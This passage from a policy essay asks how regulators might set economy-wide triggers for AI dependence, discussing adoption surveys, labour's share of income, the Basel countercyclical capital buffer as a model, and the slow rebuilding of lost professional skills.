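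The ten models were fairly small, anyone can download them, and the applicants were artificial, so these percentages don't describe any real job market. The method could still help a regulator because it needs no figures from the providers. Bone and colleagues' final run took about 24 hours on one AI processor. A regulator could send the same test applications to every popular model each month and publish how often all of them rejected the same applicant. To estimate the effect on real applicants, the regulator would also need to know which models employers use and with what instructions.

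### What adoption surveys count

Official surveys of businesses are the most obvious source of data for an economy-wide trigger. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between 21 September and 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they had, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the average among firms with at least 250 employees was 40.7% over the six latest surveys.

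Other ways of counting AI adoption give very different results. Suppose a law had imposed duties once adoption reached 30%. These four measures date from late 2025 and early 2026.

| What the survey measured | Result | Above 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI | 18% | No |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | Yes |
| People in the US who use generative AI for work | 41% | Yes |
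| Firms in four countries whose executives report using AI | 69% | Yes |

The first two figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The third comes from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The last comes from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), for which Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

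Survey wording also affects measured adoption. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. Measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), so the change in wording would have activated a trigger set at 15%. On 19 October 2026, the bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. Willison hopes the new wording won't confuse businesses but calls its effect on the results an open question, so attaching legal duties to the next few surveys would be unwise.

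None of these adoption rates measures dependence, since light and heavy users count the same. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

Businesses surveyed about AI's effects have so far reported little change. In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey saw no effect on jobs or productivity over three years.

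These answers are good evidence against large direct effects at most firms up to early 2026, but they can miss indirect effects. For example, a translation agency might use AI to halve its prices, and a rival without AI might then lose customers and dismiss ten people. The rival would truthfully say that its own use of AI had no effect on its employment, and the survey would record no job losses from AI at either firm.

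### Usage data and labour's share of income

Developers' data can show more about what people do with AI. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and some developers publish studies that sort samples of conversations by task. But each company covers only its own products, chooses what to publish, and can't see the people who run downloaded models themselves. Usage data also don't show how well people would manage without AI.

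Token volumes, which measure how much text the models process, are even harder to interpret. A programming agent may use a million tokens on a task that nobody urgently needs, while a nurse may use 500 to check a dose. Volumes also rise when models reason for longer before answering, even if people depend on them no more than before.

Labour's share of national income is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' concern. They report that for more than a century, about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) has gone to pay for work. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If that continued, 2026 would be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The two percentages are not comparable, because the 60% includes part of what self-employed people earn and the 49.6% covers only employees.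 Labour's share has fallen to a record low, but by much less than ten percentage points.

The record low doesn't show that AI has replaced workers. Profits can grow faster than wages for many reasons, including high prices, weak competition or a boom in industries that employ few people. The AI build-out could lower labour's share if chip companies earned very high profits, even if no employer replaced anyone with AI.

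Labour's share could also look healthy until late in automation. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. A trigger based on falling wages would not activate there during the years when a response was easiest.

They suggest measures that fit their argument better, such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These would be hard to define. If a law firm charges €1,000 for a contract that AI drafted and a lawyer checked, statisticians could reasonably credit AI with €50 or €900.

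### A rule that responds to total lending

Bank regulators can use an economy-wide number to set a requirement for every bank. Scoring banks individually doesn't address a lending boom in which hundreds of banks each lend a little too freely. The Basel Committee therefore added a "countercyclical capital buffer", extra capital that banks build up during a boom and can use when loans go bad.

The guide for setting the buffer starts with the credit-to-GDP ratio, which is total lending to households and businesses divided by a year's economic output. The "gap" is the difference between that ratio and its long-term trend. If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide gives a buffer of zero. At 10 points it gives 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Between those values it rises in a straight line, according to the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany*:

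$$\text{Buffer (\%)} = 0.3125 \times \text{gap} - 0.625$$

Suppose a country has €1,260 billion of lending and a GDP of €1,000 billion, so the ratio is 126%. If the trend is 120%, the gap is 6 points:

$$0.3125 \times 6 - 0.625 = 1.25\%$$

Northbank, the invented bank with €600 billion in risk-weighted assets, would need an extra €7.5 billion of capital if all its business were in that country. A bank a hundredth of its size would need €75 million. No regulator or court has to decide which bank caused the boom, and a cautious bank must hold the same extra percentage as a reckless one.

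Foreign banks can't easily avoid the rule by lending from abroad. Basel Committee member countries apply each other's buffers to internationally active banks, according to *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). For example, the German buffer applies to a French bank's loans in Germany.

The ratio can rise because GDP falls, which is a well-known weakness of the indicator. If GDP in the example dropped by 3% to €970 billion and lending stayed the same, the ratio would be almost 130% and the guide would give a buffer of nearly 2.5%. Banks would have to hold twice as much extra capital in a recession, when they should be using it. The German method avoids this by keeping the previous value whenever the economy is smaller than a year before.

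*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* groups criticisms of the gap into three areas: whether it suits the buffer's purpose, how well it predicts banking crises (particularly in emerging economies), and practical measurement problems. The paper accepts many of the criticisms but defends the gap as a robust single warning sign across many countries and crises. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, found that in a sample of EU countries the gap was not always the best guide to how much capital banks needed to cover their losses.

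The formula is only advisory. National authorities set the buffer, and they can consider house prices, risky lending or anything else they think relevant. Döme and Sigmund's *From Official Guidelines to Practice* studied these decisions across Europe and found that authorities followed neither the Basel guide nor the variables recommended by the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system. This discretion lets an authority ignore a misleading number, but it also lets the authority delay an unpopular decision during a boom, when banks are profitable and the danger seems remote.

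### What an AI version would measure

An AI version could copy the straight line but would need a different indicator, because a gap from trend detects sudden booms. For a gradual change, the level of reliance on AI matters more. If institutions' reliance rose by five percentage points every year, the trend would eventually rise just as fast, and the gap would stay small while reliance went from 10% to 80%.

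The indicator should also cover one sector at a time, since an average for the whole economy could hide a dangerous level of dependence in hospitals. Bank regulation has a precedent for this too, in a sectoral version of the buffer. According to BIS guidance, authorities can use it to target a single type of lending, such as home loans, so that each bank's requirement depends on how much of that lending it does.

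For hospitals, a health ministry could switch off AI tools at a random sample of sites under controlled conditions and record the percentage of important tasks that staff could no longer do to a set standard. Call this percentage *R*. The duty could be to keep staff in practice by having them do some of their work unaided. With invented limits, the required share of cases might rise from zero when *R* is 10% to 5% when *R* is 50%:

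$$\text{Unaided cases (\%)} = 0.125 \times (R - 10)$$

If the sample showed that *R* was 30%, every hospital would have to do 2.5% of its cases this way, or 1,000 a year for a hospital that reads 40,000 scans. Patients need not get worse care, because a doctor could read the scan alone and write down a conclusion before the AI checks it. A hospital that hardly used AI would already comply, just as a bank with plenty of spare capital doesn't have to raise more.

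AI companies' duties could also depend on *R*. As *R* rose, each supplier might have to give hospitals more notice before retiring a model, from one month up to a year. The rule would apply to small suppliers too, so it would still cover a market split evenly among ten companies. Placing the practice duty on hospitals also covers hospitals that run downloaded models, whose use no provider counts.

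The indicator for correlated mistakes would be the share of test cases in which all the popular models failed in the same way. If that share became too high in hiring, large employers might have to give a human recruiter a random sample of the rejected applications without the model's ranking. More competition between AI companies would not reliably fix the problem, because models from ten providers already reject many of the same people.

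Setting the threshold would be much harder than it is for banks. Economists can compare decades of lending data with many banking crises, but no country has yet had a crisis caused by dependence on AI, so nobody knows whether the duties should begin at an *R* of 10% or 40%. Regulators would also need a separate duty for each important skill. Capital helps a bank whatever causes its losses, but practice at reading scans doesn't help a hospital where nobody remembers how to schedule staff by hand.

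### Attribution and the problem of acting late

A regulator can apply a rule based on a total without working out which company caused a harm, but some duties still require an estimate of AI's effect. To charge AI companies for the wages that workers had lost to AI, a government would have to separate those losses from the effects of trade, interest rates and everything else. The surveys and income statistics aren't good enough for that yet. Requiring staff to practise working without software is much easier to justify, because a hospital that can't work without its software has a problem whether or not the software contains AI.

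Companies could reasonably object to duties that depend on other companies' behaviour, since a careful developer with a few thousand customers did not make a whole country dependent on AI. The answer in banking is that each loan adds to the total and a crash would hurt every lender. That argument is persuasive for an AI supplier whose customers would struggle without its product, but much less so for one whose customers could easily do without it. The rule could exempt a supplier that shows its customers cope well when its product is unavailable.

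Timing is a more serious problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests dealing with these risks as they appear, since gradual change lets people learn what is happening and respond with better AI. This would work for a biased model that a company can replace in a week, but less well for skills that take years to rebuild.

Suppose a profession has 10,000 members with 30-year careers, so about 333 retire each year, and new members need ten years of training. Colleges stop admitting students because they expect AI to take over the work. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone already in training also leaves. A law requires training to restart once the profession has lost a fifth of its members.

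| Year | Members left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Training stops |
| 6 | 8,000 | The trigger is met and training restarts |
| 16 | 4,667 | The first new members qualify |

The trigger works as planned, but the profession still loses more than half its members before the first replacements arrive. This may not matter if AI does the work reliably. Otherwise, money alone can't shorten the wait by much, and some of the people who would have taught the new students have retired.

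People can stop learning a skill because they expect AI to replace it, even when AI is still far from good enough to do so. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A count of a profession's working members would show the decline only years later, whereas a count of new students would fall to zero in the first year. Enrolments can fall for other reasons, so a drop would be weak grounds for restricting AI, but it would justify paying a few colleges to keep teaching while researchers find out whether the profession still needs new members.
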